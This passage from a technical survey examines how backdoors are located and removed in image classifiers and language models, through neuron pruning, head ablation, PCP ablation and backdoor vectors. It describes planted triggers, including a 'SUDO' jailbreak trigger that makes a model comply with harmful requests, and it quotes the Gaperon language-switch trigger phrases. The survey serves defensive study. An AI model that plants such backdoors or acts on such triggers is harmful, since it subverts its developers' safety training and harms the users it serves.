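A pruned neuron loses its incoming weights but keeps its bias, so it outputs a constant. The network needs no fine-tuning afterwards. In the main experiments, Wu and Wang used 500 clean images, $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. For the Blend attack, whose trigger is a faint noise pattern over the whole image, ANP removed 233 of the 4,810 neurons they count in ResNet-18, or 4.8%. For BadNets, too, the ASR became low only after about 5% of the neurons had been pruned.

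### Outlying channels in the weights alone

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the observation that a small trigger has to cause a large change somewhere in the network. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, viewed as a function $F_k^{(l)}$ of the input image, it has an upper bound that depends only on the weights:

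$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

Here $w_k^{(l)}$ is the row of weights that produces the channel, and $\sigma$ is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of a matrix. The formula holds for activation functions that never enlarge the difference between two inputs, such as the ReLU. All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so comparing them requires only their own weights.

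To check that the bound has something to do with backdoors, Zheng and colleagues measured how much the trigger changes each channel in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor:

$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(x_{\text{trig}})\big\|_2$$

TAC stands for trigger-activated change, and $x_{\text{trig}}$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added. In some layers a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of these also had an unusually high Lipschitz bound. The defender can't compute the TAC without the trigger, but she can compute the bound. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) therefore reshapes each channel's weights into a matrix $W_k^{(l)}$ and removes the channel if

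$$\sigma(W_k^{(l)}) > \mu^{(l)} + u\,s^{(l)}$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer. The only setting is $u$, which was 3 for CIFAR-10. Where a channel has a batch normalisation step (a learned rescaling), CLP counts it as part of the channel's weights. The method uses no images at all, and took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

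Zheng and colleagues report accuracy and ASR but not the number of channels removed. The pruning rule limits that number, because at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of the norms in any distribution can lie more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean. With $u = 3$, CLP can remove at most 10% of the channels in any layer.

The table gives the results of both methods for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the percentage before and after pruning. ANP used 500 clean images and CLP used none.

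| Attack | ASR, ANP | Clean accuracy, ANP | ASR, CLP | Clean accuracy, CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target label | 99.97 → 0.45 | 93.73 → 90.20 | 100 → 1.38 | 93.86 → 93.46 |
| BadNets, every label shifted | – | – | 93.89 → 1.06 | 94.60 → 93.69 |
| Blend | 100 → 0.46 | 94.82 → 93.44 | 99.62 → 1.90 | 94.17 → 94.07 |
| Input-aware, one target label | 98.49 → 0.88 | 93.89 → 92.62 | 97.91 → 9.88 | 93.87 → 92.78 |
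| Input-aware, every label shifted | 92.88 → 0.86 | 94.10 → 92.79 | – | – |
| Clean-label | 99.94 → 3.98 | 93.78 → 92.67 | 100 → 2.84 | 93.14 → 91.89 |
| Sinusoidal | 94.26 → 0.28 | 93.64 → 93.40 | – | – |
| Trojan | – | – | 100 → 2.06 | 94.06 → 93.54 |
| WaNet | – | – | 99.67 → 0.56 | 94.50 → 94.06 |

The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for every image, and WaNet warps the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. The clean-label and sinusoidal attacks poison only images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. The Trojan attack differs from these because the attacker chooses some neurons, designs a trigger that excites them, and then retrains the network. It is therefore unsurprising if the resulting backdoor depends on a few neurons.

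CLP also worked on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset of everyday images. With $u = 5$, which limits pruning to about 4% of the channels in a layer, the average ASR over seven attacks fell from 97.5% to 1.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.4%. Together, these results show that removing a small share of the channels in a convolutional classifier often stops a backdoor, even when the trigger is diffuse or differs from image to image.

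In the most compact example, Wu and Wang planted a backdoor in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using a square in the corner of the image as the trigger. The network has 48 convolutional channels and a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, where each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Pruning two channels in the second convolutional layer lowered the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% and clean accuracy only from 99.34% to 99.04%. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer instead left an ASR of 4.42% and lowered clean accuracy by nearly seven points. In a network without convolutional layers, trained on the same poisoned data, ANP removed 560 of the 2,000 neurons to reach an ASR of 1.93%. A backdoor with the same trigger can therefore be much harder to remove from one architecture than from another. Wu and Wang suspect that, for a simple trigger, the neurons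 most closely related to the backdoor tend to be in the early layers, which in the small network are the convolutional ones.

### Unlearning the clean task to expose the backdoor

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) damages the network on purpose. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, proceed as follows:

1. Unlearn: train the network to maximise its loss on a few hundred clean images until its accuracy is no better than guessing. Call the resulting weights $\hat\theta$.
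2. Recover: freeze $\hat\theta$ and give each filter a mask value between 0 and 1. Then choose the masks to minimise the loss on the same images, $\min_{m} L(m\odot\hat\theta)$.
3. Prune: go back to the original network and remove the filters whose masks ended up near zero.

Unlearning mostly destroys the features the network uses to classify clean images and leaves the backdoor largely intact. Recovery can only turn whole filters down, so it can't simply undo the damage. Li and colleagues think that recovery repurposes the backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features, and that the neurons' mask values fall as a result. They also observe that the network tends to give the attacker's label to every clean image after unlearning. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the easiest way to lower the loss may be to turn down the filters that push towards that label. Some of those filters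 could also be ones the network uses to recognise genuine images of the target class.

Both steps are necessary. Recovery without unlearning did not lower the ASR, and when both steps worked at the same level of detail, the backdoor survived nearly untouched. With 500 clean images, RNP reduced the average ASR of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 5.0%, and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Li and colleagues also ran ANP on the same attacks and counted the neurons that each method removed from ResNet-18. These are some of the counts:

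| Attack | Neurons pruned, ANP | ASR after ANP | Neurons pruned, RNP | ASR after RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94 | 0.53% | 41 | 0.20% |
| Blend | 42 | 0.50% | 28 | 0.33% |
| Input-aware | 69 | 9.20% | 59 | 15.24% |
| WaNet | 126 | 13.14% | 92 | 10.98% |
| Feature collision | 199 | 74.75% | 155 | 1.80% |

Across the 12 attacks, RNP removed between 28 and 155 neurons, which is 0.6% to 3.2% of the network by Wu and Wang's count. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few neurons are responsible for a backdoor and that more complex attacks create more such neurons.

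### Whether the pruned neurons are dedicated

Pruning results alone don't establish that particular neurons belong to a backdoor, although this is the usual conclusion when pruning a few neurons removes the backdoor and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. ABS and the activation patterns in BadNets give that conclusion some support.

The number of neurons a defense prunes can differ from the number of backdoor neurons. Wu and Wang removed 233 neurons with ANP to stop the Blend attack in ResNet-18. Li and colleagues, using the same architecture and dataset, removed 42 with ANP and only 28 with RNP. The two groups trained their own networks and may have used different settings, but the ASR ended up at about the same level each time, so most of the 233 removals were probably unnecessary. When Wu and Wang computed the damaging perturbation in ten steps instead of one, ANP removed 296 neurons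 from the Blend network but left the ASR at 31.3% instead of 0.5%, so it had missed more of the neurons the backdoor relied on.

Even an accurate count would only show how many neurons one has to remove to disable the backdoor, which may use many more. The two channels in the digit classifier could be the whole backdoor or just one necessary step in a longer computation. Testing whether the two channels are sufficient to produce the backdoor behavior would distinguish these cases.

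Clean accuracy isn't a reliable test of selectivity. ANP's largest loss in the table was 3.5 points, on BadNets, which suggests that some of the neurons it removed were useful for ordinary images. But the loss also depends on how many clean images the defender has. It rose from 0.7 points with 5,000 images to 7.1 with 50, while the ASR stayed below 4% throughout. Since the number of clean images can't change how a finished network stores its backdoor, much of the loss must come from mistakes in the search.

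A small loss of clean accuracy doesn't prove selectivity either. Fine-Pruning could remove more than two thirds of a layer's neurons with little effect on clean accuracy, because large networks have more neurons than they need. A neuron may therefore contribute to ordinary classification and still be dispensable. It would help to compare each result with the accuracy lost by pruning an equal number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

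Wu and Wang point out that clean networks also make errors under adversarial changes to their weights, though far fewer than backdoored networks do. They think this explains why ANP had to remove about one percentage point more of the network after 2,000 rounds than after shorter runs. Late in the optimisation, some sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor also receive low masks. In ResNet-18, one per cent is 48 neurons, more than RNP had to prune to remove the whole BadNets backdoor.

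The settings are another weak point, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check which ones work. Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor in one's own network, tuning the settings on it, and using the same settings on the suspicious network. In support, they found that a wide range of values worked for several attacks. But the $\epsilon$ they used for ResNet-18 was too large for MobileNet-V2, a smaller architecture, so they halved it. The best $u$ for CLP was about 9 on VGG-16. That value failed on the other architectures, but Zheng and colleagues found that 3 to 4 worked reasonably well on every architecture they tested. When Li and colleagues compared defences, they tuned the older ones to perform as well as possible on each attack, which a real defender couldn't do.

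### How the methods have held up

Fine-Pruning has held up worst in later tests. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 56.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.2% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. For an attack designed to blend in with clean features, the ASR rose from 71.9% to 85.2%. Neurons' inactivity on clean images turned out to be a poor guide to the backdoor once attacks became more varied. Results also differ considerably between research groups. For the sinusoidal attack on CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 0.3% in Wu and Wang's experiments and 19.2% in Li and colleagues'.

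ANP has done better, but it still fails against some attacks. The feature-collision attack trains the backdoor's features to resemble clean ones. Against it, ANP removed 199 neurons and lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points, but the attack still worked on three quarters of the triggered images. Li and colleagues suspect that the search couldn't distinguish backdoor neurons from clean ones. Zheng and colleagues report an ASR of 86.2% after ANP for the version of BadNets that shifts every label. However, their comparison gives identical results for ANP and a different defence on three other attacks, which looks like a copying error. The comparison is therefore not a strong basis for ranking the methods.

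Li and colleagues found RNP less reliable when at most 1% of the training data carries the trigger, because the backdoor is then easier to hide among clean features. This fits the prediction from superposition that rare triggers will share neurons, but doesn't test it directly. On EfficientNet, a compact architecture, RNP couldn't remove the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. For two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, increasing the defender's clean data to 5,000 images reduced clean accuracy from nearly 90% to under 30%. Li and colleagues suspect that RNP had started to prune clean neurons.

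Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in 2018 that an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor use the same neurons as the clean task. More recent work treats this sharing as normal. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) describes pruning as less effective than fine-tuning and tries to close the gap by focusing on components that matter to both the clean task and the backdoor. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. It reports that pruning the least active neurons did not remove a clean-label backdoor, and attributes the failure to neuron sharing.

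Every success of ANP, CLP and RNP described here was on an image classifier, nearly always a convolutional one. The methods work poorly on larger models that combine vision and language. Yang and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP left the backdoor's weight directions largely intact in these models.

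## Attention heads and MLP layers that carry triggers in language models

In language models, researchers have mostly looked for backdoors in components larger than neurons, such as single attention heads or whole MLP layers. An MLP layer can have thousands of neurons, so a backdoor confined to one or two layers may still be spread across many neurons.

### Early MLP layers in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, started with toy versions of GPT-2 that have three layers, four heads per layer and 338,000 parameters. They trained one version on strings of words instead of real sentences, with positive words following positive words and negative words following negative ones. The strings for a second version also included neutral words. They then fine-tuned both on data in which 3% of the strings turn negative after a trigger,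 such as the positive word "love". To measure the backdoor, they calculated the share of negative words among the ten words with the highest logits. After a positive word and the trigger, this share was 0.35 in the version without neutral words and 0.23 in the version with them.

They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer by replacing its output with its average output on inputs without the trigger. Ablating any of the three MLP layers reduced the negative share to zero. Ablating the first attention layer did too, but it also made the model's output incoherent. Ablating the second attention layer strengthened the backdoor, and ablating the third weakened it in one model and strengthened it in the other.

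They also multiplied each component's output by the matrix that normally produces the final logits, a technique called the logit lens. On triggered inputs, the output of the first MLP layer favoured only negative words, and the third layer's favoured mostly negative words. The second layer's output favoured only positive words, although ablating that layer removed the backdoor. The third layer may depend on the second, or ablating the second may simply disrupt a very small network. Activation patching didn't distinguish between these explanations, because patching any component, including the attention layers, removed nearly all of the negative output.

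### Replacing a layer with one or two directions

To test whether the MLP layers really carry the backdoor, Lamparth and Reuel replaced them with something much simpler. Their method, PCP (principal component projection) ablation, works as follows:

1. Run the model on inputs with and without the trigger and collect the outputs of one layer.
2. Subtract the average output and find the principal components, the perpendicular directions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ along which the outputs vary most.
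3. Replace the layer with a matrix that uses only the first $r$ of these directions:

$$f_{\text{PCP}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i$$

4. Tune the factors $\sigma_i$ until the model's negative share on each type of input is close to the original.

Each term is like a single term of an SVD, except that its input and output directions are the same. The replacement is linear, and the researchers can adjust only the $\sigma_i$.

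The replacement needed only one direction in the two-sentiment model and two in the three-sentiment model. Replacing the first MLP layer, the third, or both changed the negative share after the trigger by at most 0.01. Replacing the third layer didn't raise the loss, but replacing the first raised the two-sentiment model's loss from 5.46 to 6.25, so the first layer also has functions that the replacement can't reproduce.

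In the two-sentiment model, reducing the factor $\sigma_1$ to 60% of its fitted value removed the backdoor, and raising it to 110% increased the negative share from 0.35 to 0.42. In the three-sentiment model, one setting of the factors with a reversed sign almost stopped the model from continuing negative text with negative words, but made the trigger more effective.

Reproducing the 0.35 is weak evidence by itself, because Lamparth and Reuel tuned the factors to achieve it. But a single factor also had to give the right scores for four other types of input. As a check, they put a four-direction replacement in the second attention layer, and changing its factors hardly affected the backdoor. The results support the claim that the backdoor acts through one or two activation directions in an MLP layer, though any number of the layer's neurons may contribute to those directions.

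The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on paragraphs from books. In 3% of the paragraphs, they inserted a three-word trigger such as "albert and james" and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the output, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, and it was only 0.29 before any ablation.

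Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the score to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating attention in layers 2 to 8 lowered it to no lower than 0.23, and ablating anything from layer 9 onwards had no significant effect. Ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered the score by 0.13, and ablating the one in layer 3 lowered it by 0.16. If these effects were additive, ablating both would have brought the score to zero, but it only fell to 0.12. The two layers' contributions to the backdoor must therefore overlap, and the remaining effect comes through other parts of the model.

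Two-direction replacements in layers 2 and 3 gave a score of 0.19 or 0.07, depending on the factors. With the same kind of replacement, an ordinary GPT-2 Medium scored only 0.03. This rose to 0.06 when Lamparth and Reuel also overwrote 40% of the trigger words' embedding values with those of a swear word. The increase fits their view that trigger embeddings are part of the mechanism, but the backdoor still barely worked.

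They also froze parts of the model while training it on the poisoned data. Freezing the embeddings and the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 reduced the score from 0.29 to 0.10. Freezing only the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 reduced it almost as much, to between 0.12 and 0.14, even though ablating those layers in the backdoored model had no significant effect. Freezing a layer changes which solutions training can reach, so it is not a good way to locate a backdoor that formed with no layers frozen.

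### Ranking the attention heads of larger models

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked at attention heads in two models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples for 16 epochs, with a rank-16 LoRA adapter and the trigger in 10% of the examples. They planted three backdoors:

- Label change: lines of old verse placed around a news story make the model classify sports news as world news.
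- Fixed output: "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request makes the model reply with a set refusal sentence.
- Jailbreak: the word "SUDO" anywhere in a harmful request makes the model comply.

They first trained probes on the residual stream at the last token to distinguish triggered from clean inputs. From the first layer on, accuracy was between 90% and 100% for both models and all three backdoors. The probes were a small neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary, so their success doesn't show that the trigger occupies a single direction. Nor does it show that they found a backdoor, since an unpoisoned model presumably also represents whether a prompt contains the word "SUDO". Probing an unpoisoned model would have shown how much of the accuracy comes from the fine-tuning.

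To find the heads that matter, Yu and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Run the model on 96 triggered inputs and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average $\bar a_{ij}$ for head $j$ in layer $i$.
2. Run the model on 1,000 clean inputs. For each head in turn, replace its output with $\bar a_{ij}$ and measure how much more likely the attacker's output $y'$ becomes:

$$\text{CIE}_{ij} = P(y' \mid x,\; a_{ij} = \bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

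3. Average this causal indirect effect (CIE) over the inputs and rank the heads by it.
4. Set the outputs of the top $n$ heads to zero on triggered inputs and measure the ASR.

Here $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the attacker's output, so the root gives an average probability per token. Step 2 tests whether a head can help produce the backdoor without the trigger, a form of the sufficiency test, and step 4 tests necessity. A head that the backdoor needs but that has no effect by itself will therefore rank low, and the ablation may never include it.

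The table shows the ASR in percent after ablating the highest-ranked heads.

| Model | Backdoor | 0 heads | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Label change | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2 | Fixed output | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 75.8 | 60.9 | 39.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Label change | 91.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
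| Qwen-2.5 | Fixed output | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

The reduction of over 90% from ablating about 3% of the heads, which Yu and colleagues give as their summary, occurred in two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. In Qwen-2.5, the reductions were 67%, 9% and 31%, and the fixed-output backdoor became more effective again as the number of ablated heads rose from 16 to 32.

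Ablating eight attention heads barely weakened the label-change backdoor in Llama-2, but the backdoor had collapsed by the sixteenth. We would expect this if many heads each make the attacker's label more likely and their effects add up.

The two tests gave very different results for the fixed-output backdoor. One head in layer 30 of Llama-2 raised the per-token probability of the refusal sentence by about 20% on clean inputs, but ablating the top four heads left the ASR at 100%. The measure in step 2 also overstates a head's effect. If a head raised the per-token probability from zero to 0.2, a ten-token sentence would still have a probability of only $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million.

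Yu and colleagues didn't ablate 32 random heads for comparison or report clean accuracy for the ablated models. For the label-change and fixed-output backdoors, nonsense output would count as a failed attack, so some of the drop in attack success rate (ASR) may come from general damage to the model. The jailbreak result is more convincing because nonsense would usually count as a success. They counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. An ASR of 3.5% therefore means that Llama-2 had gone back to refusing.

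### Switching the backdoor with a vector

Yu and colleagues then added together the average triggered outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads:

$$V_b = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{top }32} \bar a_{ij}$$

They added this backdoor vector to the residual stream on clean inputs and subtracted it on triggered ones, at the last token, one layer at a time. As a control, they built ten vectors from random sets of 32 heads. The table shows the ASR in percent at the layer where each intervention worked best.

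| Model | Backdoor | Clean input, vector added | Clean input, random vector | Triggered input, no change | Triggered input, vector subtracted | Triggered input, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Label change | 48.4 | 1.9 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 92.3 |
| Llama-2 | Fixed output | 66.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 4.7 | 89.8 |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 85.2 | 6.7 | 75.8 | 0.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Label change | 100.0 | 0.7 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 89.7 |
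| Qwen-2.5 | Fixed output | 48.1 | 3.6 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Jailbreak | 26.6 | 0.6 | 78.9 | 55.9 | 73.1 |

The ASR on clean inputs was zero without the vector. Adding the vector raised it in every case, but to 100% only once. Subtracting the vector brought the ASR below 5% in four cases. Yu and colleagues suggest that the vector works less well in Qwen-2.5 because that model's attention heads share some parameters.

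The random vectors had little effect, which shows that the vector causally affects the backdoor. This doesn't show that the 32 heads contain the whole backdoor. Ablating those heads left the fixed-output backdoor in Llama-2 with an ASR of 69.5%, while subtracting the vector reduced it to 4.7%. Subtraction can do more than cancel the heads' contribution. In Llama-2 it worked best around layer 16, before the chosen heads in later layers had added their output, so it subtracted contributions that weren't yet in the residual stream. This could push the model away from the attacker's output even if other components were still promoting it.

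### How large 3% of the heads is

Each model has roughly 1,000 heads, so 3% is 32 heads. In a seven-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and 32 heads per layer, each head has four 4,096 × 128 weight matrices, or 2.1 million weights. Thirty-two heads have 67 million weights, about 1% of the model. A neuron in these models' MLP layers has three weight vectors of length 4,096, or 12,288 weights, so the 32 heads have as many weights as about 5,500 neurons. By comparison, Wu and Wang removed a backdoor from their digit classifier by pruning two channels.

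A head's output also has many directions, and the backdoor may use only one of them while the others serve ordinary tasks. So even the Llama-2 jailbreak backdoor's heavy dependence on about eight heads is no reason to think those heads are dedicated to it. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the eight heads together are enough to produce the backdoor behavior, or whether they affect only that behavior.

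Yu and colleagues ranked each head separately, so a search over combinations might find a set smaller than 32 that also works. For the fixed-output backdoor in Qwen-2.5, however, 32 heads were far too few, and the rest of the backdoor may be in other heads or in the MLP layers.

### Where fine-tuning can put the backdoor

Yu and colleagues' adapters changed all four attention matrices and all three MLP matrices in every layer. The backdoors could therefore be stored in either kind of component, but the search covered only the attention heads. The adapters left the embeddings unchanged, so fine-tuning didn't change how the trigger words entered the network. In GPT-2, where the embeddings could change, Lamparth and Reuel thought those changes were important. The two studies don't contradict each other, although one found evidence for MLP layers and embeddings and the other for attention heads,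 because they didn't test the same components in the same way.

Training one kind of component can also produce an effect in another. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) studied ordinary fine-tuning with adapters on three of the attention matrices and none on the MLP layers. The MLP layers still accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect, because the altered attention output passes through them. Similarly, a backdoor head could be passing on a signal produced by an altered MLP layer earlier in the network. There is some reason to suspect the MLP layers, since *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that poisoning enlarged the MLP updates more than the attention updates.

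Within an adapter, the trigger's signal may be confined to relatively few places. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports that monitoring a small subset of the matrices with adapters detected triggered prompts better than monitoring all of them. This doesn't necessarily mean that changing those matrices would control the backdoor.

### A backdoor with no important heads

Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, describes a backdoor that seems to be spread much more widely, in a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 called COCONUT. Instead of reasoning in words, the model feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input three times and then answers. The attacker trained all the model's weights together with a special embedding for the trigger, the token "cf". On true-or-false logic questions, the trigger flipped every correct answer.

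Parekh ablated the most important heads out of 144 and tested the model on 100 questions:

| Heads ablated | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 97% | 98% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 91% | 91% |
| 8 | 73% | 79% |
| 10 | 63% | 70% |

Ablating any single head lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by at most three points, or three questions. Ablating more heads lowered the ASR and clean accuracy almost in step. A model guessing on a true-or-false task would score around 50% on both, so these results look more like general damage than the removal of a backdoor.

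A linear probe still separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly after just the first reasoning step, with an AUC of 1.0. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random triggered input above a random clean one. The probe's success isn't surprising, since the attacker had trained an embedding specifically for the trigger. Compared with the ablations, this result shows why a clear signal in the activations is little evidence of how many components produce it.

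Parekh argues that the backdoor is far more distributed than ordinary ones, and compares the largest effect of a single head, 0.03, with 0.90 for backdoors triggered by text. Parekh cites *Backdoor Attribution* for the second figure, but reductions that large came from ablating many heads together. When Yu and colleagues ablated only the top-ranked head, the attack success rate fell by 15 points for the Llama-2 jailbreak backdoor and by less than four points in the other five cases, so a three-point effect from a single head is not unusual.

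The two studies differ more on groups of heads. Ablating eight of Llama-2's roughly 1,000 heads removed most of the jailbreak backdoor, and the model refused again. Ablating ten of COCONUT's 144 heads removed a much larger share of its heads but left most of the backdoor. This isn't a clean comparison between ordinary and silent reasoning, because the models also differ in size, task, trigger and training method. Ablating 32 heads in Qwen-2.5 weakened its fixed-output backdoor even less than ablating ten weakened Parekh's COCONUT backdoor.

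### Attention patterns in clean and backdoored models

Another way to look for backdoor heads is to check where they direct their attention. In BERT, an older language model widely used for classification, a trigger can attract most of the attention from the token that the classifier reads. Researchers call this attention focus drifting. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared many backdoored and clean models and found that, in the heads with this drift, the trigger received much more attention in the backdoored models than in the clean ones. An attribution score indicated that the trigger also had more influence on the backdoored models' predictions.

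This comparison shows how a clean model reacts to the same trigger, a control that the probes in *Backdoor Attribution* lack. But the researchers averaged over heads that already showed the drift, so the size of the difference partly reflects that selection. Attention also shows only where a head takes information from, and the head's output may still have little effect on the answer.

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that a trigger makes the attention patterns of certain heads unusually similar, with several heads focusing on the trigger at once. These heads may be redundant, which would fit the Llama-2 results, but neither study both examined attention patterns and tested what happens when the heads are ablated as a group.

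### Early and late layers

The studies also point to different depths. In GPT-2 Medium, only components in the first eight layers mattered much. In COCONUT, the trigger barely changed the model's leaning towards an answer in the first half of the network, and a clear difference appeared only from layer 8 or 10 onwards, depending on the task. These findings are compatible if early layers detect the trigger and later ones turn it into an answer. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also found that, in most of its pretrained backdoors, information about the trigger phrase gathers at the phrase's last token within the first layers.

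Yu and colleagues averaged and replaced the heads' outputs only at the last token of the prompt. The fixed-output backdoor has its trigger, "Current year: 2024", at the beginning of the prompt, so their ranking could miss the heads that first assemble this phrase. It would favour heads that later move the result to the end of the prompt, and there may be several of these, each sufficient on its own.

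The six cases are not enough to tell whether the trigger or the behaviour determines how many heads a backdoor needs. Backdoors with shorter triggers were not consistently easier to stop. The jailbreak backdoor, which has a one-word trigger, was the easiest to stop in Llama-2. In Qwen-2.5, however, it kept more than two thirds of its ASR after 32 ablations, while the label-change backdoor, whose trigger is several lines of verse, lost two thirds. The three backdoors also differ in their datasets and in what counts as a successful attack. Separating these factors would require planting backdoors in one model that differ only in trigger or only in behaviour.

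## Triggers that reuse existing language circuits

A backdoor may also need very few components of its own. Gaperon can already write French, so an attacker who wants it to switch to French only has to train it to recognise the trigger and connect that to whatever normally makes it write French. Most of the components that carry such a backdoor could pass the necessity test for dedication but would fail the selectivity test, because the model also uses them for ordinary text.

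The main evidence that triggers can reuse existing language circuits comes from three papers that one group at Inria, the French computer science institute, released in 2026. All three study the Gaperon models, which members of the same group had trained.

### The Gaperon triggers

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, describe models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which they trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. (The later papers call the smallest one 1B.) Besides the French trigger, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", they planted a German one, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". For each trigger, they added 25,600 English texts that change language right after the trigger, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. Each model saw each of these texts once. On 1,000 new documents, the triggers had these success rates:

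| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

French made up 24% to 39% of the models' training tokens, depending on the phase of training, while Kulumba and colleagues estimate that German made up less than 1%. The German trigger still works almost as well as the French one, but the two triggers look quite different in most experiments on the models' internals.

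### Attention heads shared with ordinary text

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that respond to a trigger and the heads that normally represent the output language, and then compared the two sets. They did this in all three models:

1. They took 1,000 English passages, split each one after 20 to 100 words, and had a language model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.
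2. To find trigger heads, they ran the model on an English opening followed by the real trigger, and again with a fake trigger in its place.
3. To find language heads, they used no trigger. They ran the model on an opening in the target language, and again on the English version of that opening.
4. In each comparison, they replaced one head's output in the second run with its average output over all runs of the first kind. They then measured how much more likely the first token of the foreign-language continuation became.
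5. They kept the ten heads with the largest effect in each comparison.

The control uses ten fake triggers for each language, all in Latin and with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger. This is stricter than using random noise. A head that reacts to any odd Latin phrase in an English text responds the same way to the real and fake triggers, so it doesn't count as a trigger head.

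The Jaccard index measures the overlap of two sets as the number of members they share divided by the number of members in either. For two sets of ten heads with $x$ heads in common, it is

$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x}$$

Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten trigger heads with the ten language heads for the same language and found an overlap index of 0.18 to 0.43, which means the two sets shared three to six heads. In the 8B model, they shared five heads for French and six for German. Random sets would have an expected index below 0.01. Even in the smallest model, which has 512 heads, two random sets of ten would share three or more heads only about 0.06% of the time.

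However, random sets of heads are an easy baseline to beat. Both comparisons score a head by its effect on the next token, and most of the highest-scoring heads are in the later layers. Two unrelated behaviours might share some heads for that reason alone. A better baseline would be the overlap between the trigger heads and the top ten heads for a behaviour unrelated to language.

Italian and Spanish have no triggers, but their openings gave largely the same language heads as French and German. This rules out the explanation that training on the triggers created the shared heads. The French and German triggers also share three of ten heads with each other in the smallest model, five in the 8B and six in the 24B.

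The same head can carry different signals, since each head in the 8B model can write in 128 independent directions. Lasnier and colleagues therefore took the most strongly shared head in each model and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the target language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between outputs for the two languages was close to zero. The value of 0.37, for French in the 8B model, is well above what two random directions in 128 dimensions would give (typically within 0.09 of zero). But it means that only about 14% of the squared length of one output lies along the other, so the head's outputs in the two situations are similar but far from identical.

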